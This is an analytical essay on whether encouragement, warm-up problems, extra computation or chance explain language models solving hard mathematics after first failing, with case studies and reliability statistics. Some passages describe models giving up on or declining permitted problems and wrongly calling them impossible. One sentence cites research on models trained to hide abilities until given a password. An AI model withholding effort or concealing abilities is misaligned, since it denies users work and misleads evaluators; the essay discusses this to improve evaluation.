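# Encouragement and Warm-up Problems in Language Model Mathematics: Real Capability Gaps or Artefacts of Training

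## What it means for a prompt to reveal or create ability

A language model sometimes fails a hard mathematical problem, then solves it after a user tells it to keep trying or first gives it an easier problem of the same kind. The model itself has not changed, so either the new text supplied a missing ability, or it brought out one the model already had, or the second attempt went better by chance.

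*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro failed to find the symmetries of an equation from black hole physics, then found them after working through a simpler equation. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), from Anthropic, describes how Claude Mythos Preview first answered that attacks on AES, a standard encryption cipher, were impossible to improve, then found a better attack on a weakened version after a researcher urged it on. In both cases, the model succeeded after a change in the prompt, which is the text a person or program gives a model before it answers. A cold start poses the hard problem without any earlier preparation in the same conversation. A warm-up has the model solve an easier problem first. Encouragement is text that tells the model it can succeed or must not give up, and contains no mathematics.

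The initial failure may have exposed a capability gap, which is a lack of knowledge or skill that remains however the task is framed, meaning however the same problem is presented. Alternatively, it may have been an artefact of the framing or of habits the model acquired in training. In that case, the failure goes away when the framing or habits change, though the model has no more mathematical skill than before. Choosing between these explanations requires some knowledge of how models produce answers.

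### Why the same model gives different answers

A language model is a very large network of connections. Training sets the strengths of these connections, called weights, which then stay fixed. To answer a question, the model takes in the text so far as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A proof of several thousand tokens takes several thousand draws, and one early draw can lead to a substitution that works or one that doesn't.

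Even with randomness turned off, so that the software always picks the most likely token, the same prompt can produce different answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation mainly to server load. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of a sum. A busy server groups its work differently from a quiet one, which can change that order and, through the altered digits, which token the software picks.

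A model's results on hard mathematics can vary noticeably from run to run. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro on the research organisation's benchmark of 48 very difficult problems. The model solved six problems in each run and eight different problems in all, so only four were solved both times. The software around the model differed between the runs, so chance may not account for all of the variation. If someone had added encouragement to the prompt for the second run, the encouragement would have seemed to explain the two newly solved problems.

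A language model computes each token from all the earlier text in the conversation. A solved warm-up problem therefore changes the probabilities of the model's answers to the hard problem that follows, without changing its weights. The effect ends with the conversation, so if the model gets the hard problem in a new conversation without the warm-up, it is as likely to fail as before.

A model first learns to predict text, and post-training then shapes how it answers, reasons and persists. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from size alone. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long intermediate work before the answer, draw on both. But training can also leave habits that look like inability. Goedecke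 (2026), in *AI models need moral support to make discoveries*, recalls that older models, when asked to count from zero to one hundred, would count to ten, write an ellipsis and finish with "99, 100", although they were able to write the numbers they skipped.

### Four explanations of a gain

When a model fails a problem at first and solves it after a new prompt, the prompt may have supplied mathematical content. A warm-up can show which kind of symmetry to look for, and a follow-up message from an expert can rule out a false lead even if it sounds merely impatient. In the extreme case, the prompt gives away the answer. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34. The model correctly outputs 57, but this doesn't show whether it can add. They propose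 changing something that matters to the sum, such as replacing 23 with 24, and checking whether the answer changes too.

The prompt may instead have made the model attempt the task seriously. Without such a prompt, a model may decline, recite the reasons why a problem is still open, or solve something easier. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a graph theory question from the 1970s, the company published the prompt. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most of it was there to make the model "actually put in the effort needed to solve the problem" (*ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*).

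That prompt also told the model to run as many as 64 agents in parallel and to spend at least eight hours before giving up. So it added computation as well as effort, and the computation alone might have been enough. Claude Mythos Preview likewise wrote about a billion tokens during the AES work. A small informal test in *Capability self knowledge is an alignment property* has the same ambiguity. With a boost to its confidence, a model got six or seven of twelve long multiplications right and gave up on the largest. It got all twelve when told to give every problem full effort and to solve it by two methods until the results matched. The post concludes that the instructions only unlocked what the model could already do. They may have, but solving every problem twice and resolving the mismatches also takes a good deal of extra calculation. The model's stated confidence on the harder half stayed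 below 1%, so a change of attitude is an unlikely cause.

Finally, the second run may have succeeded by chance. If a model solves a problem in one run out of five whatever the prompt, a failure followed by a success will occur in 16% of pairs of runs (0.8 × 0.2), and those are the pairs people write about. Rates that low occur on the hardest problems. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki counted one correct answer in eleven identical attempts at a problem of his own.

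### Separating attempts from successes

Effort is easy to mistake for skill because both raise the same score. A simple formula keeps them apart:

P(solved) = P(serious attempt) × P(solved given a serious attempt)

If a model never solves a problem without a serious attempt, its score is the share of runs with a serious attempt multiplied by the success rate of those attempts. That assumption is reasonable for a research proof but plainly wrong for a multiple-choice question, where a model can guess. Suppose a model makes a serious attempt in only 10% of runs and succeeds in 40% of those attempts. Its score is 0.10 × 0.40, or 4%. Encouragement that raises serious attempts to 90% of runs raises the score to 0.90 × 0.40, or 36%, with no new skill. Another model could show the same two scores if it always made a serious attempt in 90% of runs and a hint in the prompt raised its success rate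 per attempt from about 4.4% to 40%. Somebody has to read the transcripts to tell the two cases apart.

Mathematical content and extra computation change how likely a model is to solve a problem it attempts. Encouragement, if it works the way people suppose, changes how likely the model is to make an attempt, while luck changes neither probability.

The formula is close to Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability, which is that a model has one if it would reliably succeed when it "tries". A model tries to do a task, in this sense, if the task best explains its output, so trying requires no will or desire. They distinguish prompts that get a model to try a task from prompts that help it succeed once it is trying. Solved examples placed before a question do the first, among other things, and instructions to reason step by step do the second. The distinction is less clear in mathematics,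 because a solved example may also show the model a method.

There is experimental evidence that training can make a model less willing to attempt questions without reducing what it knows. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained copies of small open-weight models on a few hundred reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Some copies learned reactions that reflected a belief in being incapable, and others learned reactions that reflected a belief in being capable. When the models had to answer factual questions, the two versions got about equally many right. When "I don't know" was among the options, the "incapable" version chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on questions that both could answer. These questions tested recall, so the result may not carry over to week-long proofs.

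The formula also gives a reason to expect discouragement to be easier to demonstrate than encouragement. A model that already attempts nine tasks in ten can improve its performance by at most a ninth by trying more often, but its performance can fall to zero if it stops trying. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) tested short prefixes, from the promise of a $1000 reward to a statement that effort would make no real difference, on a wide range of tasks. On five older models, including GPT-4o, the demotivating prefixes reliably lowered effort and performance, while the motivating ones produced no uniform gain. This matches the pattern expected from the formula, though a language model did the grading and few of the tasks resembled research.

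This calculation can go wrong in two ways. First, "serious" is a matter of degree, and an evaluator who decides afterwards which runs were serious can dismiss any failure as not serious, so Harding and Sharadin want the test fixed in advance. Second, when serious attempts are rare, the estimate of skill is based on a small sample. A hundred cold runs of the model in the example would contain about ten serious attempts and four solutions, which is consistent with a true success rate on serious attempts anywhere from 12% to 74%.

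### What would tell the explanations apart

One success after one failure fits all four explanations. Researchers can distinguish them by running the problem many times under each prompt, swapping the warm-up for an irrelevant one, or trying a newer model.

| Explanation | Many runs under each prompt | Irrelevant warm-up | Later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical content | The gain persists, even among serious attempts | No gain | The gain shrinks as models come to know or find the content themselves |
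| Serious attempt | The gain persists; refusals and early stops fall, success per attempt stays level | May help as much as a relevant one, if it sets the model to work | The gain vanishes once training makes serious attempts the default |
| More computation | The gain persists, but disappears when both prompts get equal computation | Helps only if it leads to longer work on the hard problem | The gain shrinks if models spend more on hard problems unprompted |
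| Luck | The gain disappears | Same success rate as any other rerun | No effect of the prompt; failures become rarer as the success rate rises |

An irrelevant warm-up problem is the best single test of whether warm-ups help through their content or by increasing effort, because the model still solves a problem first but gets no hint from it. Comparison with a newer model is the weakest test, because newer models usually differ from their predecessors in skill, habits and how long they work. If a newer model solves the problem without help, that doesn't show why the older one needed it.

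### Neither a gap nor an artefact

A problem that a model could solve but never attempts does not fit well under either label. If the model wrongly says a problem is impossible, a researcher who is present can send one more message to get it to try. A model working alone gets no such message, so it drops the problem just as it would if it lacked the mathematics. Harding and Sharadin concede that if post-training worked so well that a model never attempted some task under any prompt, one would want to say that the model had lost the ability, even though it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. They also distinguish what a model can do in general from what it can do in the setting where people use it, and a model that gives up without encouragement may have the first ability but not the second.

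So a model's misjudgment of its own ability is a real defect, but it is separate from the model's mathematical ability and need not be permanent. Goedecke thinks developers will train it away, as they did with counting to one hundred, and that reports of AI discoveries will help once they enter the training text.

Models can also be too optimistic. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident about its own success, though the models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports agents that predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded on 22% of tasks. The pessimistic episodes mostly concern famous unsolved problems, and models may underestimate themselves there because the text they learned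 from is full of human failure. If so, training models to be more confident on all tasks would correct that pessimism but worsen their overconfidence elsewhere.

Warm-up problems also make it harder to tell whether a prompt reveals ability or creates it. Mathematicians look for simpler cases without being prompted. A model that solves a hard problem only after someone gives it an easier one can do the mathematics of both, but fails to connect them on its own. This is a gap in ability, though a smaller one than the model's failure without the warm-up suggested.

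### One score, one prompt

Testing a model's ability is difficult because its score depends on the prompt as well as the model. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The British government's AI Security Institute warns in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that without elicitation, testers may significantly underestimate what a model can do. It compares the possible gains to those from five to twenty times more training compute. *The Elicitation Game* notes that some abilities were discovered only long after a model's release, and studies the problem using models trained to hide abilities until they are given a password. The password contains no relevant knowledge, so failure without it is an artefact of that training.

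*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that standard prompts masked the ability of larger models on 7.7% of benchmark problems, and that asking for short answers put them ahead of smaller models that had outperformed them. Extra computation can hardly explain that gain, since short answers take less computation to generate.

Repeated attempts at a problem correct for bad luck on a single attempt. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) distinguishes accuracy, the chance of a correct answer in one attempt, from capability, whether the model can produce a correct answer at all. The usual measure of capability is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a 4% success rate, ten attempts have about a one-in-three chance of producing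 at least one correct answer. In *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, Epoch AI reports that it ran GPT-5.4 ten more times on its hardest problems, and one run solved a problem that no model had solved before.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that after 128 attempts without a success, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/128, or 2.3%. That limit applies to the whole product in the formula above, not to skill alone. If the prompt produced a serious attempt in only 1% of runs, 128 failures would be unsurprising even for a model that succeeded every time it tried.

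Scores can also mislead in the other direction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that tests before release often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. Reporting more than one number helps. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that solves 90% of tasks at least once in four attempts but none on all four, so its ceiling is 90% and its floor is zero. Evaluators trying to rule out a dangerous ability should look at the ceiling under the best prompt anyone can find. For a system that will run unattended, the floor under the prompt it will actually receive matters more.

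## A simpler equation first: GPT-5 Pro and the symmetries of a black hole

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro in August 2025, Alex Lupsasca, who studies black holes at Vanderbilt University, gave it a problem he had just solved in his own research. The model solved it only after a simpler one. Lupsasca's section of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* gives the prompts, times and answers, which is enough to work out how much the simpler problem helped.

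### The equation and its symmetries

Two numbers describe a rotating black hole completely: its mass M and its spin a, which is its angular momentum divided by its mass. Lupsasca's question concerns a field ψ around the black hole that does not change with time and looks the same all the way around the axis of rotation. Such a field depends on only two coordinates, a radius r and x = cos θ, where θ is the angle from the axis. It obeys the equation

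∂/∂r [Δ ∂ψ/∂r] + ∂/∂x [(1 − x²) ∂ψ/∂x] = 0, where Δ = r² − 2Mr + a².

The solutions describe how a black hole responds to a steady tidal pull, like the Moon's pull on the oceans. Love numbers, named after the mathematician Augustus Love, measure how strong this response is. They are zero for black holes in general relativity, and physicists suspect a symmetry when a quantity is exactly zero.

A symmetry of an equation is a transformation that turns every solution into another solution. In empty space, for example, a field that solves the equation still solves it after a shift along the axis or an enlargement. Lie point symmetries are continuous transformations that act on the coordinates and on the value of the field at each point. Sophus Lie's procedure for finding them starts with a very small transformation containing unknown functions. One works out how it changes the derivatives, requires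 that solutions remain solutions, and solves for the unknown functions. Each symmetry has a generator, an expression in derivatives that describes one very small step of the transformation. The generator of a shift along the z axis is ∂/∂z.

*Why there is no Love in black holes* (Lupsasca, 2025) shows that a version of each of the symmetries under shifts and enlargements survives for a black hole, even though one would expect its definite position and size to destroy them. A third symmetry, made up of an inversion, a shift and another inversion, also survives. The three generators form an algebra called SL(2,ℝ), which Lupsasca used to explain why the Love numbers vanish. He originally found the symmetries by running Lie's procedure on the black hole equation with a Mathematica package. He calls this "very tedious", and it was only manageable after he replaced r with a more convenient coordinate.

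### Two attempts with a warm-up between them

Lupsasca began with a cold start. He gave the model the equation and asked for its Lie point symmetries, without mentioning that it had any. The model answered that there were none beyond trivial scalings. (Multiplying a solution by a constant always gives another solution, because the equation is linear.)

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had challenged him to try a hard problem. As Lupsasca tells it in OpenAI Podcast's *How AI Is Accelerating Scientific Discovery Today and What's Ahead* (2025), Chen was crestfallen at the result and suggested an easier question. So Lupsasca started a new conversation and asked about the same kind of field in empty space, where the equation is

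∂²ψ/∂ρ² + ∂²ψ/∂z² + (1/ρ) ∂ψ/∂ρ = 0.

Here ρ is the distance from the axis and z is the height along it. The model answered correctly. Chen then suggested returning to the hard equation in the same conversation, now that the model was "primed", and Lupsasca repeated his original question.

| Conversation | Equation | Working time | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Black hole | 5 min 13 s | No symmetries (wrong) |
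| Second | Empty space | 10 min 27 s | All three generators (correct) |
| Second | Black hole | 18 min 9 s | All three generators (correct) |

By this account, Chen offered the easier question as a consolation and thought of priming only afterwards. Nobody had planned to test warm-ups, so there was nothing to compare the result with.

### How much the easier equation gave away

Setting M and a to zero removes the black hole and leaves the equation for empty space. A simple limit of this kind usually loses most of what makes the full problem hard. This one loses almost nothing, because the two equations are the same equation in different coordinates. Define

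ρ² = Δ(1 − x²) and z = (r − M)x.

This substitution turns the black hole equation into exactly the empty-space equation, for any mass and spin. The formula for ρ multiplies the two functions inside the square brackets of the hard equation, Δ and 1 − x². In empty space Δ is r², and the product is the squared distance from the axis.

The generators carry over in the same way, which anyone can check on the enlargement symmetry, H₀. In empty space it is

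H₀ = ρ ∂/∂ρ + z ∂/∂z + ½.

The ½ only multiplies the field by a constant, so the check can leave it out. The rest, applied to the coordinate z, gives back z. The black hole version that Lupsasca published, and that GPT-5 Pro also produced, looks much worse. Without the ½ it is

[(r − M)Δ ∂/∂r + (M² − a²)x(1 − x²) ∂/∂x] ÷ [(r − M)² − (M² − a²)x²].

Apply this to z = (r − M)x. The derivative of z with respect to r is x, and its derivative with respect to x is r − M, so the top line becomes

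(r − M)x · [Δ + (M² − a²)(1 − x²)].

Since Δ equals (r − M)² − (M² − a²), the square bracket simplifies to (r − M)² − (M² − a²)x². This is also the denominator, so the two cancel and leave (r − M)x, which is z again. For instance, with M = 5, a = 3, r = 10 and x = ½, the numerator is 52.5 and the denominator is 21. Their ratio is 2.5, which equals z = 5 × ½.

The same calculation for ρ gives back ρ. Such an operator's effect on the two coordinates determines its effect on everything else, so the published generator is the empty-space generator rewritten in terms of r and x. The long fractions come from the chain rule.

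When GPT-5 Pro returned to the hard equation, the conversation already contained its correct answer to that equation, in other coordinates. The warm-up contained no M, a or Δ, so the model still had to find the substitution or derive the generators some other way. But the substitution was not new. *Symmetries of Vanishing Nonlinear Love Numbers of Schwarzschild Black Holes* (2024) had already pointed out that a static gravitational field with an axis of symmetry obeys the flat-space equation in coordinates that go back to the mathematician Hermann Weyl. *Love numbers of black holes and compact objects* (2026), a review, treats this as standard background. For a non-rotating black hole, the substitution above with a = 0 gives Weyl's coordinates.

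Rotation adds very little to the problem. With u = r − M, Δ becomes u² − (M² − a²), so the mass and spin appear only in the combination M² − a². Anyone who knows the substitution for a non-rotating black hole can therefore adapt it to a rotating one by replacing M² with M² − a². Apart from a scale factor, these are also prolate spheroidal coordinates, which textbooks use for problems with elongated shapes. Training data that covers a large share of published physics and mathematics probably includes the idea in several forms.

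The warm-up may have reminded the model of a method or given it most of the answer, depending on what the model did in those 18 minutes. If it looked for a change of coordinates, it already had most of the answer and needed one more idea, which had already been published. If it ran Lie's procedure again on the hard equation, the warm-up supplied a worked example and a reason to expect three symmetries, and the model did the long calculation itself. Both routes lead to the same generators. Lupsasca's possible explanations include that the model used a coordinate map, or that it recognised a symmetry in the flat equation and guessed its curved counterpart. He thinks some mixture is likely, and he is surely right that the result is too structured to be a lucky guess.

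Lupsasca is less convincing about the warm-up itself. He takes the model's success at finding the most complicated of the three flat generators as a sign that it carried out a real symmetry calculation. But flat space in three dimensions has ten well-known conformal symmetries, and he notes in his own paper that exactly three of them preserve the symmetry around the axis, so a model could recall the ten and pick the three. In a 2026 interview transcribed in StationLM's *Doing Vibe Physics* (2026), he says that equations in flat space have been studied for 200 years, but also that none of the competing models he tried could answer the warm-up, so the question was not trivial for the models of the time.

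The choice of warm-up also matters, because Lupsasca already knew the solution. His paper explains that all the properties of the black hole equation follow from the flat one, and the warm-up is the equation it uses to show this. He calls it "the obvious warm-up" and says he started from flat space himself. Most physicists would probably have thought of removing the black hole, but they would have been less likely to change coordinates too, since setting M and a to zero in the original equation leaves it in r and x. Lupsasca posed the easy problem in ρ and z, the coordinates in which the hard equation becomes simple.

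### Priming, effort, time or luck

Lupsasca's explanation is that a problem can prime a model's recall if it is "a simpler member of the same symmetry class". On this view, GPT-5 Pro already had the relevant knowledge and the warm-up helped the model retrieve it. The mathematics fits this explanation well, but it also fits the possibility that the model stopped too early the first time.

Some evidence suggests that the model gave up early. Most such equations have no interesting symmetries, and Lupsasca says that "none" is the answer one should expect by default. The model reached that answer in about half the time it later spent on the easier equation. Once it had found three symmetries in the flat case, "none" was no longer a plausible answer for a closely related equation, so it had a reason to keep looking. One could test this by telling the model, in a new conversation, that the black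 hole equation has nontrivial symmetries and asking it to find them. If it did, the warm-up would have helped mainly by showing that there was something to find.

The model also worked about three and a half times as long on the successful attempt as on the failed one, and the second conversation took 28 minutes and 36 seconds in all. The model decided when to stop, so the warm-up may have helped by making it work longer, in which case the extra time isn't a separate cause. Testing this would require making the model work for half an hour on the question without the warm-up. If it then found the symmetries, that would suggest the warm-up helped by getting it to work longer.

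A failure followed by a success may also be due to chance, and Lupsasca reports only one cold start. He writes that the model "appears to have needed" the warm-up, but one failure cannot establish a need. Twenty cold starts would have taken the model less than two hours at the speed of the first one and would have shown whether the failure was typical.

The remaining control is an irrelevant warm-up. A number theory question would do, but another equation with known Lie symmetries and no such connection to black holes might be better, such as the Korteweg–de Vries equation for waves in shallow water. The model would then practise the same procedure without learning anything about the answer. Given the coordinate check, it would probably still fail the black hole problem, which would suggest that the flat equation helps because of its mathematical content.

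Any repeat would also need to check whether the model searched the web during the conversation, because Lupsasca's paper had been online since June 2025. He writes that the model did not have access to the paper, and he has said that the training data ended before it appeared, but he does not describe checking for web searches.

Even on the least flattering reading, the model did more than copy, because it turned a short list of flat generators into three complicated expressions and got every coefficient right. But it did not think of the flat case on its own, although the black hole equation turns into the flat one when M and a are zero. Lupsasca says in the OpenAI Podcast that developers could get better at making models think of the warm-up problem themselves.

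### How the story changed, and what later models can do

Some later accounts leave out the warm-up. In OpenAI Academy's *How Alex Lupsasca learned to trust AI for real physics* (2026), Lupsasca gives GPT-5 Pro the equation "with minimal guidance" and gets the generators back after about 18 minutes. The article mentions neither the failed cold start nor the empty-space equation. Harvard's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* also omits the warm-up, and names the model as ChatGPT-5.2 Pro, which did not exist in August 2025. Latent Space's *Doing Vibe Physics*, the notes to the 2026 interview, describes the warm-up but gives the time as eleven minutes, which seems to come from a different calculation Lupsasca did with an earlier model. A reader of only the Academy's version would conclude that GPT-5 Pro could solve the problem from a cold start, but the only recorded cold start failed.

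Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the experiment on a later model, and a rerun would now be hard to interpret. Lupsasca's paper gives the generators and the substitution, and the 2025 write-up gives the generators and the prompts, so a newer model might have seen all of this in training. A fair test would need a new equation whose connection to a simple one is unpublished.

Results on other unpublished problems suggest that a newer model would have a good chance. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a benchmark that the physicist Suvrat Raju and a colleague built from physicists' unpublished findings. The problems take leading researchers about a day. In preliminary results from September 2026, the best models solved about 60% of them on their own, and GPT-6 Astra later solved nearly 90%. These figures don't show whether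 the models would do better after a warm-up, or whether they now look for simpler cases unprompted.

In early 2026, Lupsasca and three other physicists used a public and an internal OpenAI model to study gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. According to Latent Space, ChatGPT itself picked out a special case in which a very long formula became short. GPT-5 Pro had failed to find a simpler case. But when the group moved on to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, they again supplied the easier case. Lupsasca explains in an interview transcribed by StationLM that they gave GPT-5.2 Pro the finished gluon paper, pointed out two key changes and asked it to generalise the result. It did most of the calculation in under three days. They had no reason to try it without the paper, so this doesn't show whether the model needed the easier case.

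### More time instead of a hint

Another experiment in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* makes extra time look like a possible substitute for help. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, wanted to know whether GPT-5 Pro could improve a recent theorem about gradient descent, the standard method for finding the lowest point of a function. The method starts somewhere and repeatedly moves downhill by an amount proportional to the slope:

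xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − η ∇f(xₙ).

The number η is the step size. For a convex function (one shaped like a bowl) whose slope changes at a rate of at most L, mathematicians have long known that the method works for any step size below 2/L. In *Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?*, Barzilai, Shamir and Zamani (2025) asked a new question: when does each step lower the function by no more than the step before? If that holds, progress can't stall and then speed up, so a user who sees it slow down won't be misled into stopping too soon.

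The first version of their paper proved that a step size of up to 1/L is always safe, and gave an example showing that anything above 1.75/L may not be. The example function is t²/2 up to t = 1 and then continues as a straight line. With L = 1, a step size of 1.9 and a starting point of −1.8, the first step lowers the function by 0.50 and the second by about 1.08. A later version closed the gap by proving that every step size up to 1.75/L is safe.

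Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version and asked it to improve the condition without adding assumptions. After 17 minutes and 35 seconds it returned a proof for step sizes up to 1.5/L, which covers two thirds of the gap. Bubeck checked the proof and found it correct. He also read the model's reasoning to make sure it had not searched the web, where it could have found the later version. This was the first paper he tried, so he did not pick the best result from many attempts.

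The model's proof stays close to the one it was given. It combines standard inequalities to show that each decrease exceeds the next by at least (1.5/L − η) times a squared quantity, so the proof doesn't work beyond 1.5/L. To reach 1.75/L, Barzilai and colleagues compared three points at once and added three inequalities with weights of 3/2, 1/2 and 1/2, so that the unwanted terms combined into a square, which can't be negative. Bubeck estimates that some experts could have found the model's improvement in hours, and most in a few days.

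He adds that OpenAI's internal models, which could run for a few hours, derived the optimal 1.75/L from the question alone. GPT-5 Pro fell short even though it had the paper, which contained a proof to build on and an example showing that 1.75/L was the limit. So a long enough run may replace the help of a warm-up or an earlier paper, and Lupsasca's cold start lasted just over five minutes.

But the internal models may also have been better at mathematics. Bubeck does not give the cutoff date for their training data, which could have included the optimal proof because it was already public. Having the paper may even have held GPT-5 Pro back by steering it towards the paper's original argument. Separating these explanations would require running GPT-5 Pro without the paper, running it for several hours, and stopping the internal models after 18 minutes, but Bubeck reports none of these runs.

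## The same problem eleven times: how much chance can explain

Luck could explain Lupsasca's two attempts at the black hole equation if a model's results vary enough when the prompt stays the same. GPT-5.4's eleven attempts at Naskręcki's problem give some idea of how much they vary. The problem is part of FrontierMath Tier 4, and GPT-5.4 was the first model to solve it, in early 2026. The model failed in Epoch AI's first run and solved the problem in one of the ten extra runs.

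### Ten failures and one success

The problem is to find the exact value of a sum over a family of algebraic objects. The answer is a large integer, so a lucky guess is practically impossible. In *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, Naskręcki divides the solution into seven steps and scores each of the eleven transcripts out of 7, giving half a point for a step the model only partly found. Every run started under identical conditions, with no memory of the others.

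In every run, the model identified an algebraic structure, tried small cases by brute force and worked out how two natural ways of counting were related, all within the first 20–30% of its token budget. After that the runs diverged. Ten failed, scoring between 0.5 and 4.5 with an average of 2.2, and one succeeded with a score of 7.

Only the successful run found the full last step, in which a symmetry greatly simplifies the final calculation. In run 3, the model found part of this step but answered zero because it took the vanishing of one component of the answer to mean that there was nothing to count. Three other runs ended in numerical guesses, all 6.4–6.8% too high.

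The successful run also got its answer by writing a program, but so did five of the failed runs. Naskręcki reports that runs that used at least 30% of their tokens to develop an algorithm averaged 3.4 points, while those that used none averaged 0.6, and suggests that writing code forces more rigorous reasoning. These averages leave out the successful run and run 3. With both included, the runs that submitted code average 4.0 and the others 1.0. The gap is still large, but models may write code because they have already understood the problem's structure. The scores are also rough. Naskręcki produced the analysis with Claude Code, and several totals are half a point or a point lower than the paper's step-by-step table implies.

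Transcripts can show how a successful run differed from a failed one, but one success isn't enough to establish why they differed. If Epoch had added "don't give up" to the prompt of only the successful run, a reader would have seen a real difference in the reasoning and credited the encouragement.

### How often luck looks like a good prompt

If two prompts have the same success rate p, a failure with the first followed by a success with the second has probability

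p(1 − p).

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of a failure followed by a success is p(1 − p). This is about 8% at p = 1/11 and 21% at p = 0.3, and it peaks at 25% when p = 0.5. But people usually change the prompt after they have seen a failure, and the chance that the next attempt succeeds is then p. If a model solves a problem 60% of the time, 60% of first failures will be followed by a success even if the new prompt has no effect.

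The chance of at least one success in k runs, called pass@k, rises with k and equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the success rate per run. If p is 1/11 on Naskręcki's problem, pass@k for eleven runs is 65%, so another eleven runs would contain no success about a third of the time.

One success in eleven is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 41%. The rate is probably lower than 1/11, because this problem drew attention only after a model solved it. By Epoch's count, 28 of the 48 problems were still unsolved afterwards, so Naskręcki's was one of 29 that could have drawn attention in this way. Even if the model had only a 1 in 290 chance of solving each of them per run, ten runs per problem would yield one success on average.

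Estimating pass@k from a few runs also requires some care. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, point out that putting an observed success rate into the formula gives a biased result. Their alternative is to run the model n times, count the c successes, and calculate the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

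where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With one success in eleven, this gives 45% for k = 5, while the simple formula gives 38%.

Chance has limits as an explanation, because some problems stay out of a model's reach however often it tries. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), GPT-5 solved 29% of 290 somewhat easier problems in a single run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. If it had had a 29% chance of solving each problem on every run, it would have solved practically all of them. Epoch then ran ten of the unsolved problems 100 more times each, without success. If a model had solved one of those ten on the first try with a new prompt, luck would have been a poor explanation.

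Even 132 failures are consistent with a small success rate. In Epoch's example, a model that has a 50% chance of getting each of a problem's ten steps right would need about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once. A small improvement in each step can also look like a breakthrough. If Naskręcki's seven steps were equally hard, a success rate of 1/11 would mean the model got each step right 71% of the time. Raising that to 80% would more than double the overall rate, to 21%. His transcripts suggest that the steps were far from equally hard, so a hint about the symmetry might have helped much more than general encouragement.

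Newer models still vary between runs. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) tested models on 100 research-level questions that mathematicians wrote at a workshop in May, and found that each model's performance "varies greatly between runs". In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), which tests accounting work rather than mathematics, GPT-6 Astra passed 44% of tasks in a single run but only 13% in all eight runs.

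### The failures nobody reports

Imagine that 100 people each give a model a problem it solves one time in eleven. About nine get a solution at once and have no reason to think about prompts. The other 91 tell the model to try harder, and about eight of them get a solution. Those eight are more likely to report what happened than the 83 who failed twice. Anyone who reads only their reports will think that encouragement worked every time, although the success rate was 9% both before and after it.

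Persistent users make this worse. If everyone keeps trying new prompts until they get a solution, up to eleven attempts each, about 65 people will succeed, 56 of them after at least one failure. Each of those 56 can credit the last prompt they tried, and the evidence would look equally good whether it was a warm-up, a threat or a compliment.

If the prompts make no difference, a success followed by a failure is just as likely as a failure followed by a success. But someone who already has a proof rarely runs the problem again with a different prompt, so successes that would have turned into failures go unseen. Controlled experiments count changes in both directions. *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (He, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,000 answers that a small model gave after three unrelated problems with its answers to the same questions in a new conversation.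 The earlier problems turned 35 wrong answers into right ones and 60 right answers into wrong ones. Someone who saw only the 35 improvements would have thought that a harmful change helped.

Mathematicians have complained about this kind of reporting. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, writes that "successes are announced and failures are not", and that the number of attempts, the human help and the amount of computation are often not disclosed. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* mentions a database of AI attempts at problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, in which only one or two percent succeeded. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". They gave five AI systems the same 68 open problems, allowed one attempt and at most $300 for each, and reported every result. GPT-6 Astra scored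 3% and the others scored zero.

Even when a paper reports every result, the cause of a gain can remain unclear. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol 200 conjectures sampled at random from recent papers, and it proposed proofs or counterexamples for 82. A second pass over the remaining 118 produced 26 more, and a third produced 17. No experts checked these results, and some counterexamples only exploited loose wording. For the second pass, the researchers switched to a stronger model, showed it the failed attempt, replaced the full paper with a summary of the context and turned off web search. Any of these changes could have produced the 26 additional results. A second try with nothing changed could also have produced them, but the researchers did not run one.

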